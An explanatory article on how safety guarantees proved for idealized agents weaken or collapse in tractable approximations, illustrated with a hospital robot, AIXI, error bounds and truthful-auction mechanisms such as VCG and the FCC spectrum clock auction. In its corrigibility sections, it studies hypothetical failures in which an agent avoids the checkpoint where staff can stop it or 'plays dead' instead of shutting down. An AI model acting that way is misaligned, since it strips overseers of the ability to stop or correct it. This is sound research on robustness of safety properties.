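# When a Tractable Approximation of an Idealized Agent Loses Its Safety Guarantees

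## Idealized agents, tractable approximations and what a guarantee says

An idealized agent is a decision-maker that is defined to be perfect in some respect. It might always pick the best available option, have exactly correct probabilities, or have unlimited time to compute. Such agents are easy to reason about, and AI safety researchers have proved safety guarantees for some of them, for instance that an agent of a certain design will let its operators switch it off. A tractable approximation is an agent or algorithm that runs in feasible time and is close to the idealized one in some stated sense. The AI systems that people run are approximations at best, so it matters how much of a safety guarantee still holds when its assumption of perfection is only nearly true.

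The proofs mostly concern corrigibility, non-manipulation and cooperation.

Corrigibility means accepting shutdown and correction without resisting, provoking or evading them. Nate Soares and colleagues framed the problem in 2015. According to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted an agent that tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures and stays correctable as it changes.

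Non-manipulation means leaving people's judgement intact. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or degrading someone's capacity to reason, which distinguishes it from honest persuasion. Formal work tends to target the incentive to manipulate. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, this incentive exists when influencing people raises the reward the system receives in training.

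Cooperation means that agents reach an outcome good for all of them when each could gain by exploiting the others. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

### A small decision problem

A hospital robot has to carry a blood sample to the laboratory. Delivery earns it 10 points, and each minute of delay multiplies that reward by a discount factor, usually written γ, of 0.9. The robot can take the corridor, which always takes two minutes, or the lift, which takes one minute and works 80% of the time. If the lift is out of order, the robot loses a minute discovering this. It can then turn back and use the corridor, arriving after four minutes in all, or wait for the mechanic and arrive after ten.

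A policy specifies the agent's choice in every situation it might meet, including those that may never come up. The robot has three sensible policies.

| Policy | Reward if the lift works | Reward if the lift is out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Try the lift; if it is out, turn back | 9.00 | 6.56 | 8.51 |
| Try the lift; if it is out, wait | 9.00 | 3.49 | 7.90 |

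The last column holds the expected utility of each policy: the discounted reward of each outcome, weighted by its probability. For an agent that collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps, the general formula for the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, from any situation the agent could be in. Here that means trying the lift and turning back if it is out.

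The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. A reward of one point per step forever has a total discounted value of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Error bounds also include 1/(1−γ), because a small mistake that recurs at every step adds up in the same way.

### AIXI, the extreme case

AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s, starts without the kind of knowledge the robot has about its building and how often the lift fails. It treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis and gives simpler environments exponentially more weight. After each observation it reweights the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward across all of them. Hutter's theory establishes that no other agent has a higher expected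 reward on average over all the environments, under those weights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI still does not get the highest reward in every individual environment. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) points out that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

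No computer can run AIXI, because its weights depend on the output of every possible program, and no general method can determine whether a given program will ever produce its next output or run forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can even approach the choices of AIXI, as usually defined, by running longer. This is partly because establishing that two actions have exactly equal value may take forever, even though either action would then do. An agent that accepts any action within some small ε of the best value avoids this difficulty. With a further change to the way AIXI values an infinite future, Leike and Hutter obtain a version that an ordinary program can approach in the limit. Such a program is an "anytime algorithm", meaning that one can stop it at any time and get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program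 has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

Some approximations of AIXI improve with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues report that the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. AIXI also considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses contains an agent like it. Real agents have a more ordinary version of this problem. They must rely on models that fit inside the environment they are modelling, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress in *Embedded Agency*. Such models are smaller than the environment, so they have to omit some of it.

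### Ways of falling short

Planning error is the best attainable value minus the value of the policy the agent chose, both measured by the agent's own objective. If the robot takes the corridor, its planning error is 8.51 − 8.10 = 0.41.

Objective error is the difference between the objective the agent was meant to have and the one it has. Suppose the hospital needs the lift for patients and meant to subtract a point from any delivery that used it, but the programmers forgot. The robot tries the lift and turns back if it is out of order, with no planning error. That policy is worth 7.79 under the objective the hospital intended, which is less than taking the corridor would be worth.

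Belief error is the difference between the probabilities the agent uses and those it was meant to use. Suppose the robot's figure for the lift is 70% instead of 80%. It still tries the lift and loses nothing. At 60%, the lift appears to be worth 8.02, so the robot takes the corridor and loses 0.41. It switches to the corridor when its figure falls below about 63%. A belief error can therefore have no effect up to some threshold and then change behaviour all at once, so even a small error can matter if it crosses the threshold.

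Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) give formal versions of all these errors in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* and show how to convert one into another. Suppose that wrong beliefs or a wrong objective shift the agent's estimate of any policy's value by at most ε. A perfect optimizer using those estimates then picks a policy whose true value is within 2ε of the best policy's. The bound is 2ε because the agent may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one, each by up to ε.

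Another limit is stopping a search or proof after a fixed amount of effort. If the robot plans only two minutes ahead, it doesn't reach the delivery that follows a broken lift, so it values that branch at zero. The lift then looks worth 7.20, and the robot chooses the corridor. Here the cutoff causes only a planning error of 0.41, and looking four minutes ahead would remove it.

Small shortfalls matter more when an agent relies on proof. Suppose a robot enters a lift only after proving from the building's specifications that the lift can bear its weight, and it considers only proofs of up to 1,000 lines. If the shortest proof has 1,001 lines, the robot stays out, just as it would if no proof existed. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this situation because, as Everitt and colleagues note, it assumes that agents already know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

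### Small everywhere, or small on average

The policy of waiting at a broken lift is worth 7.90 from the start, 0.61 less than the best policy. From the moment the robot finds the lift out of order, waiting is worth 3.87 and turning back 7.29, a shortfall of 3.42. Both shortfalls come from the same mistake, but the first is smaller because the situation arises only one time in five and lies a minute in the future.

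If the lift fails only once in a thousand trips, the shortfall measured from the start drops to about 0.003, but the shortfall measured at the broken lift is still 3.42.

A worst-case bound limits the error in every situation the agent could meet, while an average bound weights situations by how often they occur and so permits a very large error in a rare one. Tětek and colleagues define planning error situation by situation for this reason, and note that a model with negligible expected errors but non-negligible variance would need a very different analysis. The choice of measure also matters when an agent plans from estimates of how promising each situation is. *Approximate Dynamic Programming based on Projection onto the (min,+) subsemimodule* (2014) points out that bounding the largest error in those estimates limits how bad the resulting policy can be, but bounding their mean-square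 error does not.

Machine learning mostly provides average-case guarantees. Training reduces error on the situations in the training data, weighted roughly by how often each occurs. Safety properties often concern situations that are rare by design, such as an emergency stop.

### What becomes of the proof

A guarantee for an idealized agent has the form "if the agent is optimal, or its beliefs are exact, then it has the safety property." If the agent is only nearly optimal, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to it, though the agent may still be safe. One has to find the step of the proof that relied on optimality or exact beliefs and work out what follows when that step holds only approximately. There are three possible outcomes.

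Sometimes the property holds exactly as before. If no route on the robot's map enters the operating theatre, the robot will never drive in, however badly it chooses among its routes. Inspecting the map is enough to prove this, without assuming that the robot chooses optimally. The best of the less trivial examples come from auction theory, where researchers have studied the question most thoroughly.

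In other cases the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. A classic example, which Singh and Yee proved in 1994 and which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out, concerns an agent whose estimate of each situation's value is off by at most ε everywhere. The agent always takes the action that looks best by those estimates. Misranking two actions can cost it at most 2γε at a single step: ε for overrating one, ε for underrating the other, and a factor γ because the estimates concern the next step. Repeat that at every step and the total loss is at most

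2γε/(1−γ).

The bound is 18 times the original error at γ = 0.9 and 198 times at γ = 0.99. It is loose, but it shrinks to zero with ε, so better estimates always give a better guarantee.

This bound limits lost reward, but an agent can lose little reward and still break a safety rule every time, if breaking it barely reduces the agent's reward. A safety guarantee should bound the violations themselves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives such a bound for a single decision. The probability of a corrigibility failure is at most a constant times the error, and the constant shrinks as the designer widens the margin by which safety outweighs other goals.

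The remaining possibility is that the property fails at any error above zero. Suppose the lift is locked and the robot can choose between the corridor and a back passage that also takes exactly two minutes. The corridor runs past the nurses' desk, where staff can stop the robot. The designers add a rule that ties go to the corridor, which guarantees that a perfect optimizer passes the desk on every trip. But if the robot's value estimates are off by a billionth of a point, it may rank the passage first and never pass the desk again. The robot then loses the safety property without losing any reward, since both routes are optimal.

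In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) found that a shutdown guarantee can either weaken gradually or collapse within the same model. They perturb the agent's environment rather than its planning. They start from a decision problem in which every policy within ε of optimal reaches a shutdown state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar problem, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in fewer than N+1 steps, provided that it does not "play dead". Playing dead means going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave again. The theorem is false without this condition, because an arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and a near-optimal policy may then never shut down.

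### Scaling down

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, named the general worry in a post, *Robustness to Scale* (2018). A proposal is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being sufficiently powerful. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts people and takes only actions that the predicted people would approve of. This works as intended if the predictions are perfect, but otherwise the errors may multiply as the system stacks many predicted people together, and it can end up optimizing for an effectively random goal. Garrabrant asked only that a design fail gracefully when its capabilities fall short, not that it keep working. A later commenter summarized the test as whether a proposal works only "in the limit of optimality".

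One participant in the discussion found this less interesting than the problem of scaling up, because a component can be checked empirically. If it tests well above the level at which the whole system would fail, they saw no strong reason for concern.

This reply seems right for a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the error, and engineers treat most tolerances this way. But it holds only if there is a level above which the system is safe. With the tied routes there is no such level, because any imperfect estimate leaves the robot free to avoid the desk. The test must also measure the error that matters, and tests mostly measure averages. If the lift fails once in a thousand trips, the hospital might well watch five hundred deliveries without seeing what the robot does when the lift is out.

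## Why truthful auctions stop being truthful when the optimum is approximated

Auction theory has a famous guarantee of truthfulness that depends on exact optimization, but in some practical problems nobody can optimize exactly. A mechanism, or set of rules, is truthful if each participant does best by reporting its real preferences, whatever the others report. The idealized agent here is the auctioneer, who has to find the best possible outcome. Its planning error is the value lost by settling for a worse one.

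### Combinatorial auctions and the VCG rule

In a combinatorial auction, a seller offers several items at once and buyers bid on combinations of them. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) gives the example of a buyer who would pay $200 for a television, $150 for a video recorder and $450 for the pair, but only $200 for two recorders. If the seller auctioned each item separately, this buyer would have to bid on the television without knowing whether they would also get a recorder.

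The auctioneer wants the allocation with the highest total welfare, the sum of the values bidders place on what they receive. Only the bidders know those values, and they may misstate them to get a better deal.

For a single item, the economist William Vickrey described a solution in 1961: the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding too low can then only lose a purchase worth making, and bidding too high can only win one that isn't. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends the idea to any number of items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation x with the highest total reported value, and bidder i pays

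pᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(x).

Here wⱼ(x) is the value that bidder j reported for x, the sum runs over everyone except bidder i, and hᵢ is any amount that bidder i's report cannot influence. Usually hᵢ is the highest total the others could have reached without bidder i, so each bidder pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total. With one item, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

The proof that VCG is truthful takes only a few lines. Let vᵢ(x) be bidder i's real value for the chosen allocation. Its utility is that value minus the payment:

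vᵢ(x) − pᵢ = vᵢ(x) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(x) − hᵢ.

The first two terms add up to the total welfare of x, counting bidder i's real value and the others' reported values. Bidder i cannot affect hᵢ, so it wants the auctioneer to choose the allocation that maximizes this total. The auctioneer maximizes the total reported value. If bidder i reports its real values, the two totals are the same, so the auctioneer finds exactly the allocation that bidder i would have chosen.

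The last step assumes that the auctioneer finds the maximum. In combinatorial auctions, finding it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. One remedy is to keep the payment formula but use a fast algorithm that finds a good allocation instead of the best one. Nisan and Ronen call the result a VCG-based mechanism.

### A lie that pays

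Three bidders compete for two items, *a* and *b*. Bidder 1 offers 10 for both items together, bidder 2 offers 9 for *a*, and bidder 3 offers 9 for *b*. The best allocation gives *a* to bidder 2 and *b* to bidder 3, for a welfare of 18. A greedy algorithm accepts bids from highest to lowest, skipping any that include an item already sold. It sells both items to bidder 1, for a welfare of 10.

If bidder 2 instead reports 11 for a, the algorithm accepts that offer first, rejects bidder 1 because a is taken, and then accepts bidder 3. To set bidder 2's payment, the auctioneer reruns the algorithm without bidder 2, which gives both items to bidder 1 for a value of 10. With bidder 2 present, the other bidders get a value of 9. Bidder 2 therefore pays the difference of 1 for an item it values at 9 and gains 8, whereas an honest report would have gained it nothing.

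Bidder 2 would also have gained 8 if everyone had been honest and the auctioneer had found the optimum, so the lie made up for the algorithm's mistake. Nisan and Ronen point out that bidders have no other reason to lie in a VCG-based mechanism. A bidder's utility still equals total welfare plus a constant, so a lie helps the bidder only when it leads the algorithm to a better allocation.

This lie is risky because bidder 2 has to guess when the algorithm's first choice would be wrong. If bidder 3 values b at only 0.5, that choice is right, and the same lie leaves bidder 2 worse off.

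| Bidder 3's value for b | Bidder 2's report for a | Winners | True welfare | Bidder 2 pays | Bidder 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 (honest) | Bidder 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 11 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 9 (honest) | Bidder 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 9.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

The right report now depends on what bidder 3 does, which a truthful mechanism is meant to prevent. The problem gets worse when several bidders are guessing at once. Nisan and Ronen imagine a single-item auction with a faulty algorithm that gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the price of the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice does better by bidding just below Bob, but then Bob wants to bid below Alice, and Carol may end up with the item.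 Each lie improves welfare only as calculated from the other bidders' reports, which may also be false.

### Exact search over fewer outcomes

Approximation algorithms that are maximal in range stay truthful with VCG payments. Such an algorithm finds the exact optimum within a restricted set of outcomes that doesn't depend on the bids. The usual proof of truthfulness still applies, because the resulting auction is an ordinary VCG auction with fewer permitted outcomes. Nisan and Ronen's example is an algorithm that sells all the items as one lot to the bidder who values the lot most. It needs very little computation and, with n bidders, achieves at least 1/n of the best possible welfare.

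When all three bidders are honest, the one-lot algorithm, like the greedy algorithm, gives both items to bidder 1 and falls short of the optimum by 8. But if bidder 2 now reports 11, it wins both items, pays 10 and loses 1, since the lot is worth only 9 to it. No lie can produce the better allocation, because the algorithm cannot split the items. *Inference Auctions* (2026) describes a design based on this principle, in which users bid over the scheduling of their requests and the auctioneer maximizes welfare exactly over a fixed set of schedules.

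Nisan and Ronen's main theorem is that, leaving aside bids that produce exact ties, any truthful VCG-based mechanism for combinatorial auctions must use a maximal-in-range algorithm. *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2010) restates this as requiring the algorithm to achieve the same welfare as some maximal-in-range algorithm on every input. The greedy algorithm does not meet this requirement. It splits the items for some bids, so the split is in its range, but it does not choose the split for the honest bids, even though that would give higher welfare.

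If a bidder could get the algorithm to choose a better allocation by lying, that bidder would lie. A truthful mechanism therefore leaves no improvement that a single bidder could bring about. But some improvements might require several bidders to change their reports together, even though none of them would gain by changing theirs alone. The theorem's proof handles these cases by substituting reports one bidder at a time.

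Suppose the mechanism is truthful, but when the bidders' real values are v, the algorithm picks a worse allocation than y, the best one in its range. Since y is in the range, the algorithm picks it for some other set of reports, w. Let z be a third set, in which each bidder's values are the same as in v, except that the bidder places an enormous value on what it receives under y.

1. Start at w, where the algorithm picks y, and switch the bidders to their z reports one by one. If a switch made the algorithm abandon y, one of two lies would pay. Either a bidder whose real values were those in z would gain by reporting w, or a bidder whose real values were those in w would gain by reporting z. Truthfulness excludes both, so the algorithm still picks y at z.
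2. Switch the bidders from z to v one by one. At every stage y is still the best allocation in the range. If the algorithm dropped y when a bidder returned to its real values, that bidder could restore y by exaggerating, and would gain by doing so. Truthfulness excludes this too, so the algorithm picks y at v, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Applying the second step to the greedy algorithm identifies the lie from the example. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 start with enormous values for a and b, so the algorithm splits the items. It still splits them when bidder 3's value drops back to 9. When bidder 2's value also drops back to 9, the algorithm switches to bidder 1, and bidder 2 gains by exaggerating.

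### What the restriction does to the outcome

A mechanism that searches a restricted set can deny a bidder an item that nobody else wants. If the mechanism is not optimal, its set must be missing some way of dividing the items. Suppose each bidder wants exactly its share under the missing division and nothing else. The bidders aren't competing, so the auctioneer should give each of them what it wants, but the mechanism cannot choose that division. For example, if bidder 1 stays away from the one-lot auction, either bidder 2 or bidder 3 gets both items, including one it has no use for, and the other gets nothing.

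Nisan and Ronen call a mechanism reasonable if it always gives an item to the only bidder who wants it. They prove that a truthful VCG-based mechanism for combinatorial auctions can be reasonable only if it is optimal. They expect most natural algorithms to be reasonable, including greedy ones and those that improve an allocation step by step. If so, these algorithms are not truthful under VCG payments unless they are optimal.

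For a large class of problems in which the auctioneer buys services at the lowest total cost, Nisan and Ronen prove that a truthful VCG-based mechanism either always finds the optimum or is arbitrarily far from it on some inputs. Suppose a message can travel over link A, which costs its owner 3, or link B, which costs its owner 5, and the algorithm wrongly picks B. If the algorithm would switch to A when B's cost rose to 1,000, the owner of B could claim a cost of 1,000 when it was really 5. The false claim would reduce the total cost by 2, and under VCG payments the owner would be better off by the same 2. A truthful mechanism must therefore keep choosing B at 1,000 and at any higher cost, even though A still costs 3.

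Both arguments rely on reports having no upper limit, since they use a value or cost large enough to outweigh everything else. They also rely on the algorithm being deterministic. Nisan and Ronen left open whether similar theorems hold for combinatorial auctions with bounded valuations or randomized algorithms. The theorems cover versions of VCG that weight some bidders more than others, but they do not rule out truthful mechanisms with quite different payment rules, which exist for some kinds of auction.

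### No lie gains more than the shortfall

Although most approximation algorithms destroy exact truthfulness, the proof still limits how much a lie can gain. Take the others' reports as given. If bidder i is honest, its utility is the welfare that the algorithm achieves, minus hᵢ. If it lies, its utility is the welfare of whatever allocation results, again counted at its real values, minus the same hᵢ. That welfare cannot exceed the optimum, so

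gain from lying ≤ optimal welfare − welfare achieved with an honest report.

In the three-bidder example, the right-hand side is 18 − 10 = 8, and bidder 2 gains the full 8 by lying. For a maximal-in-range algorithm, the best allocation in the range can replace the optimum in this inequality, because no lie can lead to an allocation outside the range. The right-hand side is then zero, however far the algorithm is from the true optimum.

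If the algorithm is always within ε of the optimum, no bidder can gain more than ε by lying. Approximate truthfulness therefore weakens in proportion to the planning error, much as a reinforcement learner's reward guarantee does.

Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, observed the effect in simulated markets where AI agents bid for computing services. They kept the same VCG payments and greedy allocation, and varied how the services depended on one another. Under two of the dependency structures, the greedy allocation is provably optimal, and they found no misreport that gained an agent more than rounding error at any of twenty combinations of demand and capacity. Under the third structure, some agent could gain by lying at each of the thirteen combinations where the greedy allocation fell short of the optimum, but not at the seven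 where it was exact. They conclude that truthfulness "rests on exactness of the allocation rule."

The shortfalls that produce these gains can be small. In a separate test of the third structure under high load, the greedy allocation fell short of the optimum in about 15% of 2,000 rounds, and in the worst round it still reached 95% of the optimum.

More computation can reduce the incentive to misreport. *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which several advertisers bid to influence a single generated image. Each advertiser's value depends on how well the image matches that advertiser's caption, as scored by a fixed model. The auctioneer can't search all possible images, so it generates a number of candidates, picks the one with the highest welfare and charges VCG-style prices. Sun and colleagues found that the incentive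 to misreport shrinks as the number of candidates grows, but doesn't vanish, because the bids also steer the image generator. If the auctioneer generated the candidates without using the bids, picking the best of them would be maximal in range.

### When a 1% error is too large

The bound on gains from lying may still be useless in a large auction, because it limits the gain to a fraction of *total* welfare, and one bidder's stake is usually a tiny part of that total.

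In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission completed an auction in which it bought broadcasting rights from television stations and moved the remaining stations into fewer channels, freeing spectrum for wireless internet. Nearby stations can interfere with each other, so any channel assignment had to satisfy more than a million constraints. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), who had advised the commission on the auction, report in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* that they could not solve the national optimization problem exactly even with weeks of computing time.

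Under VCG, a station that sells its rights receives the difference between two maxima: the highest total value that the other stations could get from broadcasting if this station went off the air, and the highest total they could get if it stayed on. With 2,000 stations, each maximum is the sum of up to about 2,000 station values, so Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, calculate that a 1% error in either one would shift the price by 20 times the average station value. In their 2017 working paper, *Deferred-Acceptance Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, they judged that this would ruin "even an approximate dominant strategy property", meaning that honesty would not even be close to the best report. By the same arithmetic, keeping the error below 1% of an average station's value would require computing the maximum to within 0.0005%.

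Some of this error would be harmless, since hᵢ can be any amount that the bidder doesn't influence, but only if the auctioneer applied the same hᵢ whether the bidder won or lost. An auction that pays losing stations nothing applies the error only to those that sell. A station whose price came out far too low would then do better to exaggerate its value and keep its licence.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues accept that approximate VCG would make honest bidding nearly optimal if the approximation were good enough. But with the approximations they could achieve, a station's price might differ from its true VCG price by several orders of magnitude. The stations also could not check the computation, because the law kept bids confidential. A station that doubted the result might have manipulated its bid anyway. The commission chose a different design, in which honest bidding is best even when the auctioneer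 fails to find the optimum.

### Average-case bounds

The shortfall bound covers the worst case, in which the liar knows exactly what everyone else will report. Most bidders have to bid without knowing this, so they care about their expected gain from lying, which cannot exceed the algorithm's expected shortfall over the bids they might face.

In the three-bidder example, let p be the probability that bidder 3 values b at 9 rather than 0.5. If bidder 2 reports 11, it gains 8 with probability p and loses 0.5 otherwise, so lying raises its expected payoff only if p is above 1/17, or about 6%. Below that, bidder 2 does best by reporting truthfully, even though the greedy algorithm still sometimes misses 44% of the possible welfare.

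In *Average-case analysis of VCG with approximate resource allocation algorithms*, Vorobeychik and Engel (2011) use an algorithm's average performance to bound the incentive to lie, and illustrate the bound with combinatorial auction data. They argue that state-of-the-art allocation algorithms essentially eliminate this incentive. They also offer a sampling technique that makes a profitable lie harder to compute.

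This is consistent with the spectrum auction, where the available algorithms did not get close enough to the optimum. For smaller auctions, it is a good reason not to worry much about a tiny planning error, as long as the bidders know little about one another. A bidder that has learned its rivals' values from earlier auctions can choose to lie only when the algorithm goes wrong. It is also risky to rely on lies being hard to compute. As Nisan and Ronen note of other attempts to make manipulation hard, the difficulty they knew of was only in the worst case, and a profitable lie may be easy to find in a typical case.

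## Auction rules that stay truthful without finding the optimum

Nisan and Ronen's theorem applies to auctioneers who keep the VCG payments. If an auctioneer changes the payments or the way bidders take part, honest bidding can be a bidder's best strategy even when the allocation algorithm regularly misses the best allocation. The proofs rely on another property in place of optimal allocation. That property is usually easier to guarantee but may hold for fewer kinds of bidder.

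### Charging winners the lowest bid that would have won

Suppose the auctioneer in the three-bidder example keeps the greedy algorithm, which accepts bids from highest to lowest, but charges each winner its threshold, the lowest bid that would still have won given everyone else's bids. Bidder 2 wants item *a*, which it values at 9, and bidder 1 offers 10 for both items. If bidder 2 reports 11, it wins. But it would have lost with any report below 10, so it pays 10 and ends up 1 worse off. Under VCG payments, the same lie gained it 8.

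*Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* (Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, 2002) proved that threshold payments make a family of algorithms truthful for bidders who each want a single bundle of items. The main condition is monotonicity, which means that a winning bidder must still win if it offers more money or asks for fewer items. Each bidder then faces a single threshold price for its bundle, set only by the other bids, so its own bid can affect whether it wins at that price but not the price itself.

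- If the bundle is worth more than the threshold, an honest bid wins at a profit. A lie either leaves the result as it was or throws the profit away.
- If the bundle is worth less, an honest bid loses and costs nothing. The only lie that changes the result wins the bundle at a loss.
- Asking for extra items doesn't help either, because the threshold for a larger bundle is at least as high.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the allocation. Greedy algorithms are monotone because a higher bid moves a bidder up the list, to a point where the algorithm has given away fewer items. Optimal algorithms are monotone too, apart from complications with ties, so monotonicity is a weaker requirement than optimality. But an approximation can easily violate it. A general-purpose search that the auctioneer stops after an hour might find an allocation that includes a bidder who offers 9 but miss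 it when the same bidder offers 10. Milgrom and Segal note that a sealed-bid auction in which losers pay nothing can't be truthful unless its allocation rule is monotone.

The payment must also equal the threshold. If the auctioneer charges less, a bidder whose value lies between the price and the threshold loses the auction by bidding honestly and would gain by exaggerating. If the auctioneer charges more, an honest winner can lose money. This happens when Lehmann and colleagues combine VCG payments with a greedy algorithm that ranks bids by price per item. In their example, one bidder offers 10 for *a*, a second offers 19 for both items and a third offers 8 for *b*. The algorithm accepts the first and third bids, and the VCG formula charges the first bidder 11 for an item worth 10. That bidder's threshold is 9.5, the second bidder's price per item.

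How much welfare the auction achieves depends on the ranking. Ranking bids by price divided by the square root of the number of items requested guarantees at least 1/√k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of items for sale, or a tenth for 100 items. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more, even when every bidder is honest. Typical results are much better than the worst case. In the three-bidder example, bidder 1 scores 10/√2, or about 7.1, so the algorithm accepts the other two bids and finds the optimum.

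Threshold payments protect against lies by individuals, but not against collusion. Suppose the auctioneer goes back to accepting the highest bids first, and bidders 2 and 3 agree to report 11 each. Both win and pay nothing, because either bid is enough to exclude bidder 1, and the other bidder would then have won even with a bid of zero. Milgrom and Segal describe this weakness in auctions that greedily accept the best bids.

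### Bidders who want more than one bundle

The truthfulness proof assumes that bidders are single-minded, meaning that each wants one particular bundle and places no value on anything that doesn't include it. This is sometimes realistic. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that must buy the right to emit every pollutant it produces or shut down. They also report that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand were almost single-minded, since each typically wanted all the locations in one area.

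A bidder with several bids in the same auction can gain by lowering one so that another wins. Suppose the algorithm ranks bids by price per item, and a rival offers 12 for *a*. A second bidder values *a* at 10, *b* at 10 and the pair at 30. If it bids honestly, its bid for the pair ranks first at 15 per item. It wins both items, pays the rival's 12 per item, or 24 in total, and gains 6. If it bids only 23 for the pair, the rival's bid ranks first and the rival wins *a*. The second bidder then wins *b* with its separate bid, pays nothing because no one else bid for *b*, and gains 10.

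Lehmann and colleagues prove that no other payment rule would fix this. Suppose one bidder offers 10 for *a*, and a second wants *b*, either alone or with *a*. If the second bidder reports less than 10 for *b* alone, the algorithm gives it the pair when it reports more than 20 for the pair, and only *b* when it reports less than 20 for the pair. The auctioneer can charge different prices for the pair and for *b*, but neither price can depend on the second bidder's own report, because the bidder would then report whatever made the price lowest.

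A bidder must prefer the pair if it values the pair at just above 20, and *b* if it values the pair at just below 20. At that threshold, the difference between the two prices must therefore match the extra value of adding *a*. That extra value is about 10 if *b* alone is worth nearly 10, and about 20 if *b* alone is worth almost nothing, so no single price difference can be right in both cases. An optimal algorithm avoids the problem because the point at which it switches to the pair depends on the value of *b*.

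### Searching a fixed set exactly

Algorithms that are maximal in range stay truthful whatever combinations the bidders want, because they search a fixed set of outcomes exactly.

When n bidders compete for k items sold as one lot, the auction's guarantee of 1/n of the best possible welfare improves to 1/k if there are fewer items than bidders. The best allocation then gives items to at most k bidders, so at least one of them contributes at least 1/k of the welfare. That bidder values the whole lot at least as much as its own part, and the lot goes to whoever values it most.

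With 100 items and at least 100 bidders, the one-lot auction guarantees only 1% of the best possible welfare, compared with 10% for the greedy auction with threshold payments. But the one-lot auction, unlike the greedy one, allows bidders with complicated preferences. An auction that permits more outcomes can do better, but the auctioneer must still be able to search all of them.

### A price that can only fall

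The US Federal Communications Commission bought back television spectrum using a descending clock auction, which allows for failed computations. The Commission first offered stations high prices for their broadcasting rights, then lowered the offers in rounds.

1. The commission sets a base price, which it lowers from round to round. Each station's offer is the base price multiplied by the station's "volume", a fixed number.
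2. Before lowering a station's offer, the auction software checks whether the station could stay on the air alongside every station that has already chosen to. If the software finds a workable assignment of channels, the offer falls, and the station either accepts the new offer or leaves the auction for good.
3. If the software finds that no workable assignment exists, the station's offer freezes.
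4. When no offer can fall any further, the stations still in the auction sell at the last price they accepted.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues define a station's volume as the square root of the product of the population it reaches and the number of stations it might interfere with. A station that interferes with many others takes up room that several might share, so it gets a higher offer, which keeps it in the auction longer and makes the commission more likely to buy it. Stations with small audiences tend to be worth less to their owners, so offering them less saves money.

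The checks in step 2 are NP-hard, and the auction needed about 75,000 of them. The commission limited each check to a minute to keep the auction moving. The team built a specialized solver and tuned it on problems from simulated auctions. In new simulations, it solved more than 96% of the checks within the minute, compared with about 80% for the best available off-the-shelf solver. If a check ran out of time, the software treated the answer as "infeasible" and froze the offer.

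A small example shows what a time-out does. Three stations stand in a line, and only one channel is left. The middle station interferes with both of its neighbours, so the channel can carry either the middle station or the other two. The northern station is worth 6 to its owner, the middle one 8 and the southern one 5. The outer stations each have a volume of 1, and the middle one has a volume of 2.

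When the base price drops below 6, the northern station leaves the auction and stays on the air. The middle station can no longer broadcast, so its offer freezes at 12. The southern station still can, so its offer keeps falling until it leaves at 5. The commission buys the middle station for 12. This is efficient because it takes a station worth 8 off the air and keeps two worth 11 in total.

Now suppose the check on the southern station times out just after the northern one leaves. The southern station's offer freezes at about 6, and the commission buys that station as well as the middle one. It spends about 6 more and takes stations worth a total of 13 off the air instead of 8.

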